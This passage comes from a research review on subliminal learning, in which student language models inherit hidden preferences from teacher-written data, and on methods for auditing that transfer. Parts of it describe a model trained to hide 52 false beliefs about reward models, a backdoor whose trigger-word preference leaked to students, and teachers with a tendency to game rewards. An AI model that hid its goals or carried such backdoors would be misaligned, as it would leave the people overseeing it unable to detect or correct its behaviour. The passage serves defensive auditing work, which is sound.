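| Remove the student's vector from the student | More than half of the preference disappears | More than 80% disappears |
| Generate the numbers with the base model plus the teacher's vector | Students acquire the preference | Students acquire 50% of the usual preference |
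| Generate the numbers with the vector removed from the teacher | Almost nothing transfers | Nothing transfers |

The last test is the most useful for showing inheritance. It removes only one direction from the teacher's activations and leaves its prompt or fine-tuning in place, so a student of the altered teacher is an unusually well-matched control. That student does not acquire the preference, which is strong evidence that the direction carried the preference.

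However, the vector explains only part of the effect. Adding it to the base model at one position improved the model's predictions of the teacher's numbers only about a third as much as the cat prompt did. The abstract of *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* on the ICML website attributes subliminal learning to a single vector. The full paper adds the word "primarily", which fits these results better.

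The explanation also doesn't cover every kind of model or training. In the small network that classifies handwritten digits, students did little better than guessing when the researchers froze all the weights except a constant shift. In language models, the researchers saw no transfer of prompted preferences under full fine-tuning, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Others have found transfer in both cases, but the researchers could not reproduce Nief and colleagues' result with gradient descent.

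### Preferences that a vector doesn't capture

If the student learns the teacher's vector, a preference should transfer only when that vector can produce it. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 16 animals. For each animal, they added the prompt's vector to the base model and measured how often it named that animal. They then trained a student and measured how often it did so.

The two rates had a correlation of 0.75 across the animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never made the base model name the animal, and no student acquired the preference. Peacocks seemed to be an exception, since the vector worked well but the preference did not transfer after two passes through the data. The preference did transfer after ten passes, at about the rate the vector had produced.

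A developer could use this test to screen a teacher before training any students. The questions have to distinguish a preference for the animal from a tendency to name it, because a strong enough vector makes a model name the animal even when asked for its least favorite one. For Llama and OLMo, the researchers therefore counted only vector strengths at which this kind of mistake stayed below 10%.

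A preference that fails the screening test may still transfer. The test covered only animals and one main training recipe, and Feng and colleagues got a liking for kangaroos to transfer by changing the recipe.

A student can also learn the vector without showing any preference. When the researchers gave teachers random vectors, the students learned those too, but their answers to ordinary questions took on no recognizable trait. An aligned vector is therefore evidence that the student learned from that teacher, but only a behavioral test can show that the student has the preference.

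A poorly aligned vector doesn't rule out an inherited preference in the student either, because noise in the training signal can weaken the alignment. Chen and colleagues improved the alignment substantially by correcting for how strongly each direction affects the numbers.

### How the direction grows during training

Liu and colleagues studied how a student acquires a preference during training, a process they call *trait-direction drift*. Despite the name, they measured it from the student's answer probabilities, not its activations. They used fixed questions with several possible answers and recorded how the student's probabilities for those answers changed from the base model's. They combined the changes into one score, which rises when the probabilities shift in the direction that the teacher's prompt would shift them.

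They also scored each number sequence in the training data:

gap = log P(sequence | preference prompt) − average of log P(sequence | neutral prompt),

where the average is over several neutral prompts. A single sequence can have a negative gap. But the teacher wrote the sequences under the preference prompt, and on average a model never gives its own text a lower log-probability than another distribution does. The expected gap under the teacher is therefore zero or more, and it is positive if the prompt changes the teacher's numbers at all. Most of the signal sits in a few places. The five most affected tokens in a sequence carried about 70% of its total gap, counting positive and negative contributions alike.

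At the start of training, a sequence's gap only weakly predicted how a single training step on it would change the student's drift (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). The researchers then sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained one student on each group. After 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated with its student's drift at 0.77 to 0.85.

Small consistent effects can add up until they exceed random variation. Suppose each step moves the student 1 unit toward the preference on average, with independent random variation of about 20 units. The variation hides the effect of a single step. After 10,000 steps, the student has moved about 10,000 units, while the random variation has grown to only about 20 × √10,000 = 2,000 units.

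The contrast between the two sets of correlations exaggerates how much accumulation matters, because averaging over a group also removes the differences between individual sequences. A fairer test would correlate group averages after one step as well. Another limitation is that the ten students in each setting came from one training seed.

Limiting the drift gives better evidence that it matters. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that applied whenever the score left a narrow range around the base model's value. The share of Qwen students' answers that named owls fell from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the original model's 1.1%. For dogs, it fell from 28.9% to 13.6%, compared with 10.3% for the original model. Accuracy on the number task hardly changed for Qwen but fell by about 4 points for Llama. Developers can use this penalty only for a trait they already suspect.

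The score can also rise without any visible change in behavior. A Llama student of a teacher that preferred whales shifted clearly toward whales, by 4.3 on the researchers' scale, but it named them in only 0.6% of answers, compared with 0.5% for the original model.

### Why transfer weakens between models

Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers each write 40,000 number sequences under an owl prompt. Each student trained on the 10,000 sequences from one teacher with the largest gaps, measured with the student's own base model. The table shows how often the students named owls, with their final drift in parentheses. Drift scores are best compared within a column because each student model has its own scale.

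| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% (+12.8) | 1.0% (−2.9) | 2.1% (−1.4) |
| Llama | 1.0% (+1.0) | 6.8% (+6.8) | 1.5% (−1.3) |
| Gemma | 2.1% (+2.2) | 0.8% (−1.3) | 29.3% (+13.1) |

In five of the six cross-model pairs, the selected sequences had a larger average gap at the start than those in the same-model case. This is evidence against the simple explanation that another model's numbers contain no signal the student can detect. The students also learned the data, predicting 96% to 100% of the tokens correctly.

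The students of other teachers did not move steadily in one direction. Both Gemma students were still drifting toward owls at step 500 but ended below their starting point. The Qwen students also moved toward owls early, then moved back. Liu and colleagues don't establish why the initial signal did not accumulate.

The steering-vector account may explain this. Adding a cat vector to a model changes how it talks about animals. It also changes the numbers the model generates, in ways unrelated to cats and specific to that model. Only this second effect remains after the data is filtered. Vectors from OLMo made OLMo better at predicting its own teacher's numbers but worse at predicting Qwen's.

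A student can fail to inherit a teacher's preference even when both models come from the same family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested students of a Qwen2.5-7B teacher that preferred cats. Students also built on Qwen2.5-7B named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. For students built on four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. An auditor should therefore not treat models of different sizes from one release as sharing a base.

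### Reading token scores instead of activations

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores that two models give to possible next tokens. These scores are called *logits*, and the model converts them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δ_v(x) = logit of v in the student − logit of v in the base model.

The method computes the change in logit for every token in the vocabulary at, for example, the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. It lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A token can rank high even if neither model would write it there, so the method can detect changes that the models' ordinary answers don't show.

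For the cat student, "cats" ranked first, appearing in the lists at 11.7% of positions, and "cat", "kitten" and "kitty" were also near the top. If each list were a random selection of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, each token would appear at about 0.07% of positions. Some of the other high-ranking tokens were meaningless fragments of code.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with activation differences on versions of Qwen3-1.7B that had learned false facts about baking cakes. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and helped an investigator more at every mixture, from no web text to twice as much web text as training documents. It therefore works better under the dilution that made the activation method fail.

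The comparison covers only one small model and one subject, though. It also used the logit-lens version of the activation method, which is weaker than Patchscope. Three of Diff Mining's four authors, including Minder, also contributed to the earlier study, so they had no obvious reason to make the older method look bad.

They also tested a harder case, a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Its developers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then trained it to hide them. One pass over web text produced words related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate. Multilingual text also produced color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, so an auditor should try several kinds of text.

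The researchers already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to find out that the belief concerned recipes and reward models. When a model has learned about several subjects, grouping the words that tend to rise together can help. For a model trained on cakes and code, this produced one group of mostly baking words and another of mostly programming words.

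Diff Mining needs the logits for the whole vocabulary, and both models must split text into the same tokens, but it doesn't need access to activations or weights. An auditor who has the weights can also use other methods, such as working directly from the weight changes.

In a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These reflect R1's reasoning style rather than its preferences. With a real teacher, a change in style this strong could easily hide a weaker change in preference.

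Mixing in web text also caused a false lead, since it often raised the scores of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that chat training had suppressed these words and that the web text brought them back. Subtracting the logits of a control student trained with the same web text, rather than those of the base model, should remove most of this rise.

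## Comparing models with different architectures through shared features

A teacher and its student often have different architectures, which makes subtracting one model's activations from the other's meaningless. The lists of activations may differ in length. For each token, a layer of GPT-OSS-20B computes 2,880 numbers and a layer of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B computes 4,096. Even when the lengths match, the same position in the list can mean different things. For example, if one tiny model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), both represent cats equally well, but subtracting gives (1, −1), which looks like a large difference. The models may also split text differently, so that "1989" is one token for one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", for the other.

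### One dictionary for two models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models with different architectures by describing both with one set of features. A *feature* is a direction in activation space that represents something recognizable, such as legal language or winter weather. A *crosscoder* is a small network that learns a shared dictionary of features for two models. It takes both models' activations for the same text, selects about 200 of 131,072 features, and uses them to approximate each model's activations. Each feature has one strength for both models but a separate direction in each, so "cat" can be a single feature even if its direction is (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other.

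Because the models split text into different tokens, the researchers matched stretches of text and used the activations at the end of each stretch. The "9" in the second model above would pair with "1989" in the first. This matching worked on more than 99% of 1,000 test texts.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to find shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and left 90% for both. For models A and B, training minimizes

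|x_A − x̂_A|² + |x_B − x̂_B|² + αL,

added up over all the text. Here x_A is model A's real activations, and x̂_A is the version rebuilt from the shared features and those reserved for A:

x̂_A = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ.

In this sum, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction in model A. The sum for model B has the same form. The last term, with a small weight α, revives features that have stopped firing. The crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models' activations as accurately as possible, and it can't use a feature reserved for A to reconstruct B's.

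### What the reserved features contained

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two pairs of models using 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats. Claude Opus 4.1 described each feature based on the texts that activated it most strongly, and flagged features that might matter for safety. The researchers then examined the most promising ones.

| Model | Compared with | Features reserved for this model |
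|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with the Chinese Communist Party; Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese foreign lending |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refusing requests for copyrighted text; identifying itself as ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Agreement with the Chinese Communist Party |

Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but they hadn't known about the copyright one.

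They checked these features by steering the models, adding or subtracting each feature's direction. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening the party feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening the feature made its answer more truthful. On 30 questions about the United States, strengthening the exceptionalism feature made Llama's answers steadily more boastful, while steering Qwen left its answers at the lowest rating. Strengthening a copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening the feature stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the original.

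### Features wrongly called exclusive

Researchers decide in advance how many features to reserve, so this kind of crosscoder will label thousands of features exclusive no matter how similar the two models are. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured the errors on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The crosscoder with reserved features recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives. They give no error rate for the real models because nobody knows which of those models' features are truly exclusive.

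The rate is probably high. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's reserved features and 351 of Llama's, and most concern subjects that any chatbot's safety training covers. Violence accounts for 60 of Qwen's flagged features and 96 of Llama's, and hacking accounts for 51 of Qwen's and 35 of Llama's. Both models also refuse requests on these subjects in similar ways. The researchers singled out only nine features as politically distinctive.

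They also tested exclusivity without the crosscoder. They trained a simple linear map to translate one model's activations into the other's, steered each model with its own version of a feature, and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. All the political features scored 5, the maximum, but so did features for hiking trails, snowstorms and installing software on Linux. A top score may mean only that the translation failed. For example, one feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translated version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user".

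Crosscoder results also vary between training runs. Across five runs with different random seeds or shares of reserved features, the party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and the features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and foreign lending two or three times each. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder can therefore easily miss a real difference.

### Looking for inheritance instead of differences

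Jiralerspong and Bricken built their method to find differences between models, and they make no claims about where a feature came from. An inherited preference is something the student and teacher have in common, so an auditor would have to start from the shared features. But a shared feature is weak evidence of inheritance, since the crosscoder could describe Llama and Qwen mostly with shared features even though they come from different companies. The researchers even translated a direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen by averaging the ten best-matching shared features, and the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

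A feature that the teacher and student share but a suitable reference model lacks would be stronger evidence of inheritance. As before, the best reference is a control student, followed by the student's base model. An unrelated model is a poor choice, as the DeepSeek model in the table shows. DeepSeek trained it on R1's reasoning, but its party feature may have come from its base model, since Qwen3-8B was built from the same base and has a similar feature. Comparing it only with GPT-OSS, which seems to lack the feature, would make R1 look like the source.

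No study seems to have tested this approach on an inherited preference, so it remains an inference from related work. The closest test is by Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, and its results suggest that the approach could miss a good deal. They studied math students that wrote their own solutions while a teacher assigned probabilities to each token. One crosscoder covered three models: the student before this training, the student after it, and the teacher. For each feature, they calculated every model's share:

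share = size of the feature's direction in that model / total size in all three models,

with an adjustment for models whose activation lists differ in length.

Two of the three teachers had features that were mostly their own, 42 for one and 30 for the other. If the student had acquired these features, its share of them would have risen, but the share was 0.19 both before and after training, and no single feature's share changed by more than 0.015.

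Training changed how often the student used features it already had. When the teacher was JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, a feature for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often in the student after training, and 34% less often in the teacher than in the original student. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often after training and 52% more often in the teacher. Over 98% of frequently used features changed by less than 20%, so these two were exceptions.

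An ordinary crosscoder can't show this, because it gives each feature one strength for all the models together. Yu and colleagues therefore put the same version of the student into both student inputs and kept the teacher's input fixed. If S is the sum of the crosscoder's weights for the two student inputs, replacing the old student's activations h with the new student's h′ changes the signal that makes features fire by

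S(h′ − h).

The teacher's contribution cancels, so any change comes from the student.

If preferences are inherited in the same way, an auditor who looks for a feature missing from the reference model will find nothing, because the reference has the feature too and just uses it less. The auditor should instead compare how often the feature fires in the student and in the control student. The method works on versions of the student that the crosscoder never saw in training, so it should also work on a control student. It can measure how often the feature fires in the teacher only if the teacher's activation vectors are the same length as the student's, which limits its use for comparing models with different architectures.

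Changes in how often features fire can affect behavior. In another experiment, training a student on the teacher's solutions before the main distillation made it better at math. Yu and colleagues added the resulting changes in feature use to a student that had skipped this training, without altering its weights. Its accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had received it. Assigning the same changes to the wrong features didn't help.

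These results may not carry over to preferences. The teachers were closely related to their students, and one of them barely changed its student. Yu and colleagues also reserved no features for the trained student, so their crosscoder's bias toward shared features could have hidden a weak new feature. They cite an earlier study in which training on solutions from a separate, stronger model created many new features.

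An auditor also has to check that a "shared" feature does the same thing in both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It classed 18,940 crosscoder features as shared based only on the size of their directions, but some of these features pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. Steering both models with a shared feature would show whether it has the same effect in each.

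### Comparing only what the models write

An auditor can avoid the problem of mismatched activations by comparing the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models answer the same 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and the language model summarized each group in a sentence such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

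They compared this with a feature-based method, which ran the same answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, to find features that fired more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Neither method used the internals of the models under comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how either would perform against a crosscoder.

Kempf and colleagues judged the proposed differences by five criteria. They measured the first two on 500 new prompts:

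- frequency: the share of prompts on which the behavior appears
- accuracy: how often, when it appears, the predicted model shows it more strongly
- interestingness: how much the difference would matter to a researcher or developer if true
- abstraction: whether it concerns single words and symbols or the model's general behavior
- acceptance rate: how many proposed differences a language-model judge confirms on the original answers

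Frequency and accuracy need separate scores. Earlier work had combined them in a measure equivalent to

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A behavior that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1. A behavior that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time gets the same score, although the first is much better evidence of a difference.

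The two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness overall, but the language model's descriptions were consistently more abstract. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that the newer one "uses tables", while the feature method found more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The feature method was more accurate on this pair (72% versus 63%).

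Both methods also detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial tips gave harmful advice. The language model's description of this advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of prompts. Only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption shows when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those, both the trained model and the original made the assumption in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, though they didn't test this.

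Internal access is therefore most useful when a model may represent something that its answers to the test prompts don't show. It also lets an auditor steer the model to check whether a feature drives a behavior. Token probabilities alone may not be enough. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) used them to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, even across model families. But when Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which the two Gemini versions disagreed most, they found mainly formatting differences.

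When the teacher is a commercial model, an auditor can often only compare answers, because a crosscoder needs the activations of both models. The auditor could first compare the student's answers with a control student's, then check whether the teacher's answers differ from those of the control's teacher in the same ways. This would test for inheritance directly and work for any architecture, but it would only detect preferences that the chosen prompts bring out.

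## Recovering an unnamed preference from weight changes

A developer who trains a student on a teacher's data usually doesn't know which preference to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require a guess, called STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles). It assumes that a teacher's preference, such as a love of owls, leaves the same faint mark on everything the teacher writes, from number sequences to news summaries, while the skills students learn vary from one dataset to the next. The weight change that recurs most evenly across datasets is therefore a candidate for the trait.

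### How STIFLE finds a direction

One teacher writes several datasets, and the researchers train a fresh copy of the same base model on each. The *update* Δ_j is the list of all the weight changes that dataset j caused. A direction v is a pattern of weight changes, scaled to length 1. The coefficient

c_j(v) = Δ_j · v

measures how far dataset j moved the model along that pattern. The method uses four quantities:

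- The mean update, Δ̄, is the average of all the updates.
- The inconsistency of a direction, ρ(v), is the variance of its coefficients divided by the square of their mean. Doubling every coefficient leaves it unchanged, so a small trait can be as consistent as a large one.
- The scatter matrix, S, is the average of (Δ_j − Δ̄)(Δ_j − Δ̄)ᵀ. It records how the updates spread around their mean, and vᵀSv is the variance of the coefficients along v.
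- The estimator is S⁻¹Δ̄, rescaled to length 1. In simple cases, this divides each part of the mean update by its variance.

In an invented example with three datasets, each update consists of a trait part and a capability part at right angles to each other:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.005 | 200 |
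| Capability | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.5 |

In the mean update, the capability component is four times as large as the trait component, so an auditor who only averaged the updates would mostly find the capability. Dividing each component by its variance gives 200 for the trait and 1.5 for the capability, so the resulting estimate lies almost exactly along the trait direction.

The auditor can divide each part separately here because the two sets of coefficients are uncorrelated. Their deviations from the mean are 0.05, 0.05 and −0.10 for the trait and −2, 2 and 0 for the capability, and the products of the paired deviations add up to zero. In general, the auditor has to invert the whole matrix. For nine LoRA adapters with about 20 million weights each, S has 20 million rows, but an algebraic shortcut reduces the work to inverting a nine-by-nine matrix.

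### The theorem and its three assumptions

Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate points close to the trait under three assumptions:

- Every dataset moves the student toward the trait, and by much more even amounts than it strengthens any shared skill.
- The tasks don't require the trait, so datasets that strengthen a skill more don't also transmit more of the trait.
- The datasets are varied enough that changes specific to one task cancel out in the average, and these changes are unrelated to the shared ones.

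The theorem covers the case where the shared skill is at least as large as the trait in the mean update. It limits how much of the estimate's squared length can point away from the trait:

share pointing away ≤ (ρ_trait / ρ_capability)² + a small error.

Here ρ_capability is the lowest inconsistency of any shared skill, and the error depends on how closely the second and third assumptions hold. In the example, the inconsistencies are 0.005 and 0.167, so the limit is about 0.09%. The actual share is smaller, about 0.006%.

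The first assumption matters most. Egan and colleagues base it on a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, but that theorem covers only the direction of a small training step. The size of the step depends on the data, so only experiments can show whether a trait transfers evenly.

### Ten tasks, with one held out

Egan and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love one of nine animals and had it write data for ten tasks. For six tasks, it continued a list of numbers, first names, colors, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. For the other four, it wrote code, solved math problems, answered common-sense questions and summarized news stories.

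The researchers removed references to the animal with text rules, then had GPT-4.1 look for subtler ones. For the lists of names from the lion-loving teacher, GPT-4.1 rejected more than three quarters of the examples that had passed the text rules. "Lionel" and "Leo" were the names it rejected most often.

For each task, they computed the direction û from the students of the other nine tasks. They then changed the weights of the tenth student to

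base + Δ − α(Δ · û)û.

Setting α = 0 leaves the student unchanged, and α = 1 removes the entire component of its update along û. For every task except code, some α of at most 1 removed the preference without harming performance. Such an α also removed the preference for code, which had no performance measure. For the six list tasks, however, good performance only meant following the requested format.

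The held-out task is essential because STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no unusual trait. For example, the updates (4, 0) and (0, 2) have nothing in common, since each changes a different weight. Yet both have a coefficient of 4 along the direction (1, 2), ignoring its length, so the inconsistency is zero. Such a direction exists for any set of updates in which none is a combination of the others, a condition that nine updates in 20 million dimensions almost certainly meet.

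The proof avoids this problem by inverting S only within the space of the trait and the shared skills, but an auditor doesn't know that space. In practice, Egan and colleagues add a constant to every variance, which doesn't rule out accidental directions. The evidence for a trait is therefore an effect on the tenth student, not agreement among the nine updates. The tenth student's update wasn't used to choose the direction, so an accidental direction would barely overlap with it.

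The experiments don't show how much dividing by the variance contributes, because the researchers report no comparison with the plain mean update. They also don't report running the estimator on data from a neutral teacher, although they made such data for their control students. All ten students could share a habit unrelated to owls, such as giving short answers, and the estimator would favor that habit for the same reason it favors the trait. An auditor should also compute the direction for a neutral teacher and compare the two.

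### Amplifying the direction to read it

A direction is only a list of millions of numbers, so the auditor still has to find out what it does. Egan and colleagues raised α well beyond 1 and asked the model for its favorite animal, its least favorite animal, and unrelated facts such as the capital of France.

At values between about 1 and 5, the preference returned and task performance fell sharply. Between about 5 and 8, the model stopped giving one-word answers and mentioned the animal in reply to all three kinds of question. At higher values, it wrote nonsense. An auditor who knew nothing about the teacher could therefore notice the animal in answers where it doesn't belong.

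This amplification is strange because the formula leaves 1 − α times the original component. At α = 6, the component is five times its original size and points the opposite way. The model favors the animal, although it might be expected to avoid it, and Egan and colleagues don't explain why. They report no test with negative values of α, which would strengthen the component without reversing it.

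The amplified text may also reveal the subject of a preference without showing whether the student likes or dislikes it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The result was different for the color crimson. Students of crimson-hating teachers named it as their favorite in only 3% of answers, while students of crimson-loving teachers did so in 65%. Once amplification has suggested a subject, the auditor should ask the unaltered student about it.

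The auditor needs such questions anyway to remove the trait. Egan and colleagues recommend lowering α to the smallest value at which a probe no longer detects the trait, and nobody can write that probe before identifying the trait.

An auditor can also amplify the difference between two models without changing any weights. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses *logit-difference amplification* to bring back failures that fine-tuning has suppressed. Applied in the opposite direction, the method exaggerates what training added to a student:

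log P = log P_student + k(log P_student − log P_base) + constant.

Suppose training raised the probability of "owl" from 1% to 2%. With k = 4, the word would appear in about 25% of answers instead of 2%. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier uses of this method by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Are STIFLE's failures mostly harmless?

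Egan and colleagues acknowledge that their method will miss a trait that passes unevenly through different datasets. They call this failure "largely benign" because a student won't reliably inherit such a trait or show it across many situations.

That argument confuses variation between training datasets with variation between situations in which people use the student. A single dataset can transmit a trait strongly enough for the student to show it everywhere. In the paper's experiment, students trained on a whale-loving teacher's summaries named whales almost 100% of the time, while a giraffe-loving teacher's summaries transmitted no preference. A developer who trained only on the whale summaries would get a student with a strong preference, however little the other datasets transmitted.

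In the invented example, the estimate gets worse if the trait coefficients are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Their mean is still 1, so a student whose weights moved by the average update would move just as far toward the trait as before. But the variance is now 0.5, and dividing the mean by the variance gives 2 for the trait, compared with 1.5 for the capability. As a result, 36% of the estimate's squared length now lies along the capability's direction.

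Conditional traits are harder to recover, and Egan and colleagues leave them to future work. Their teachers had the same prompt for every task, so the trait was always active. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) argues that a rule with a rare trigger leaves the teacher's output probabilities unchanged wherever the trigger is absent. If so, most datasets would contain almost no trace of the rule for STIFLE to detect.

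The evidence on this is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues studied a rule about female names and French, which did pass to students through number sequences. With 90,000 sequences, though, they had to train the students on the teacher's token probabilities. A student trained only on the numbers needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered in French, while Egan and colleagues used at most 10,000 per dataset. The rule matters even though it rarely applies, so a trait doesn't have to appear everywhere to be worth finding.

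A student can also inherit a conditional trait without its condition. *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, a forum post, describes teachers that preferred owls only after a trigger word. The teachers generated the training data without that word, and their students preferred owls even without the trigger. Such a leak would make the trait easier to detect, but according to the post, a better-hidden trigger might leak less, and some references to owls may have slipped through the data filter.

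The other failure Egan and colleagues discuss involves traits that help with the tasks. They consider this unlikely for preferences, personas or sycophancy. It seems more likely for a tendency to game rewards, since a teacher with that tendency could do well on any task with a weak grader. Training on varied tasks helps only if some of them don't reward the trait.

If amplification reveals nothing, the auditor can conclude only that no trait satisfying the assumptions was transferred. A developer could still use STIFLE to screen a teacher before training the real student. This requires a base model that matches the teacher's, permission to query the teacher, and enough computing power to train several small adapters. An outsider with only the finished student can't generate the datasets.

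### Finding the word in one student's weights

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that needs only one student and its base model. Its "weight lens" compares the student's LoRA update with directions that represent particular words. To get the direction τ_w for a word w, the researchers average the base model's activations at the end of phrases such as "This is a cat" and subtract the average for the other candidate words. They rescale the result to length 1 and score the word by

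s(w) = Σ_m |τ_wᵀ ΔW_m|²,

where the ΔW_m are the student's changes to the matrices that write into the model's main stream of activations. A high score means that training changed these matrices a good deal along that word's direction.

The researchers used the weight lens to score 12,688 English words for 30 students whose teachers each favored one of three animals or three colors. The teacher's favorite ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. A closely related word ranked first for the other six, "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. When the researchers ranked only 30 animals or colors by their probability in the student's answers, the favorite came first for at most 17 of the 30 students. On the same short lists, the weight lens ranked it first for 25.

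Like STIFLE, the weight lens always ranks some candidate first, even for a student with no trait. But here the researchers did test students of neutral teachers, and they used ten of them to estimate each word's normal score. When the candidates were English words, the highest score relative to that norm separated all 54 available students with a trait from the neutral ones.

The lens works well for traits that have a name, but a rule about when to answer in French may not match any single word's direction. Squaring the projection also gives an update and its exact opposite the same score. The researchers gave all their teachers the trait through a prompt, so it is unclear how well the lens would work on a preference that a teacher acquired in training.

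### Distill to Detect

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, expose a hidden preference by training a third model to imitate the suspected one. The imitation is deliberately crude, so that it copies the preference but not the student's habit of keeping quiet about it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the suspected model's base.
2. Attach a *cartridge*, a small set of trainable internal values that act like extra tokens at the start of every prompt. The best size was 16 tokens.
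3. Train the cartridge on 5,000 everyday instructions, so that the copy's token probabilities match those of the suspected model.
4. Have automated auditors question the copy.

The suspected models were versions of Llama-3.2-3B that had learned to favor owls or the soft drink Fanta. They were trained on number sequences using probabilities assigned by a teacher prompted to have the same preference. Talaei and colleagues chose versions that often revealed the preference when asked about it but hardly ever mentioned it otherwise.

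Two auditors, an agent called Petri and the investigator from AuditBench, ran 30 sessions each. For comparison, the researchers also imitated the suspected model with a LoRA adapter and with full training. The table shows how often the auditors named the right preference.

| Model questioned | Owl: Petri | Owl: AuditBench | Fanta: Petri | Fanta: AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
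| Copy with cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Copy with LoRA adapter | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Fully trained copy | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

The cartridge did best in every column, though the rise from 13% to 30% is only from about four sessions to nine and could be chance. The other copies learned the preference too. When asked about sodas, the fully trained copy named Fanta 74% of the time and the cartridge copy 80%, but the auditors didn't know to ask about them.

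Talaei and colleagues attribute the result to the cartridge's small capacity. It can't copy everything that training changed, so it learns the strongest and most consistent part. In the owl model, the eight strongest components of the change in token scores contained 86% of the shift toward owl words but only 51% of the total change. Cartridges smaller or larger than 16 tokens amplified the preference less, as this explanation predicts.

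But small capacity can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers varied the rank of the LoRA adapter from 1 to 256, Petri's success rate on the Fanta model stayed between 33% and 47%, and the smallest adapters did no better than the large ones. The researchers attribute the difference to how the preference got into the model. The teacher's preference came from a prompt, and a cartridge acts on the model in the same way as a prompt, so it can recreate the prompt's effect almost directly. This doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, since the method also worked in 29 of 30 sessions when the prompt described an owl in 272 tokens without naming it. But a preference that a teacher acquired through ordinary training might be harder to recover.

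A preference can remain detectable after further training. The researchers trained an owl model on math problems with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy from 68.5% to 78.5%. With the cartridge, Petri identified the preference in 28 of 30 sessions afterward, compared with all 30 before. The results were weaker for another base model, Qwen3-4B, where the cartridge raised Petri's success rate from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

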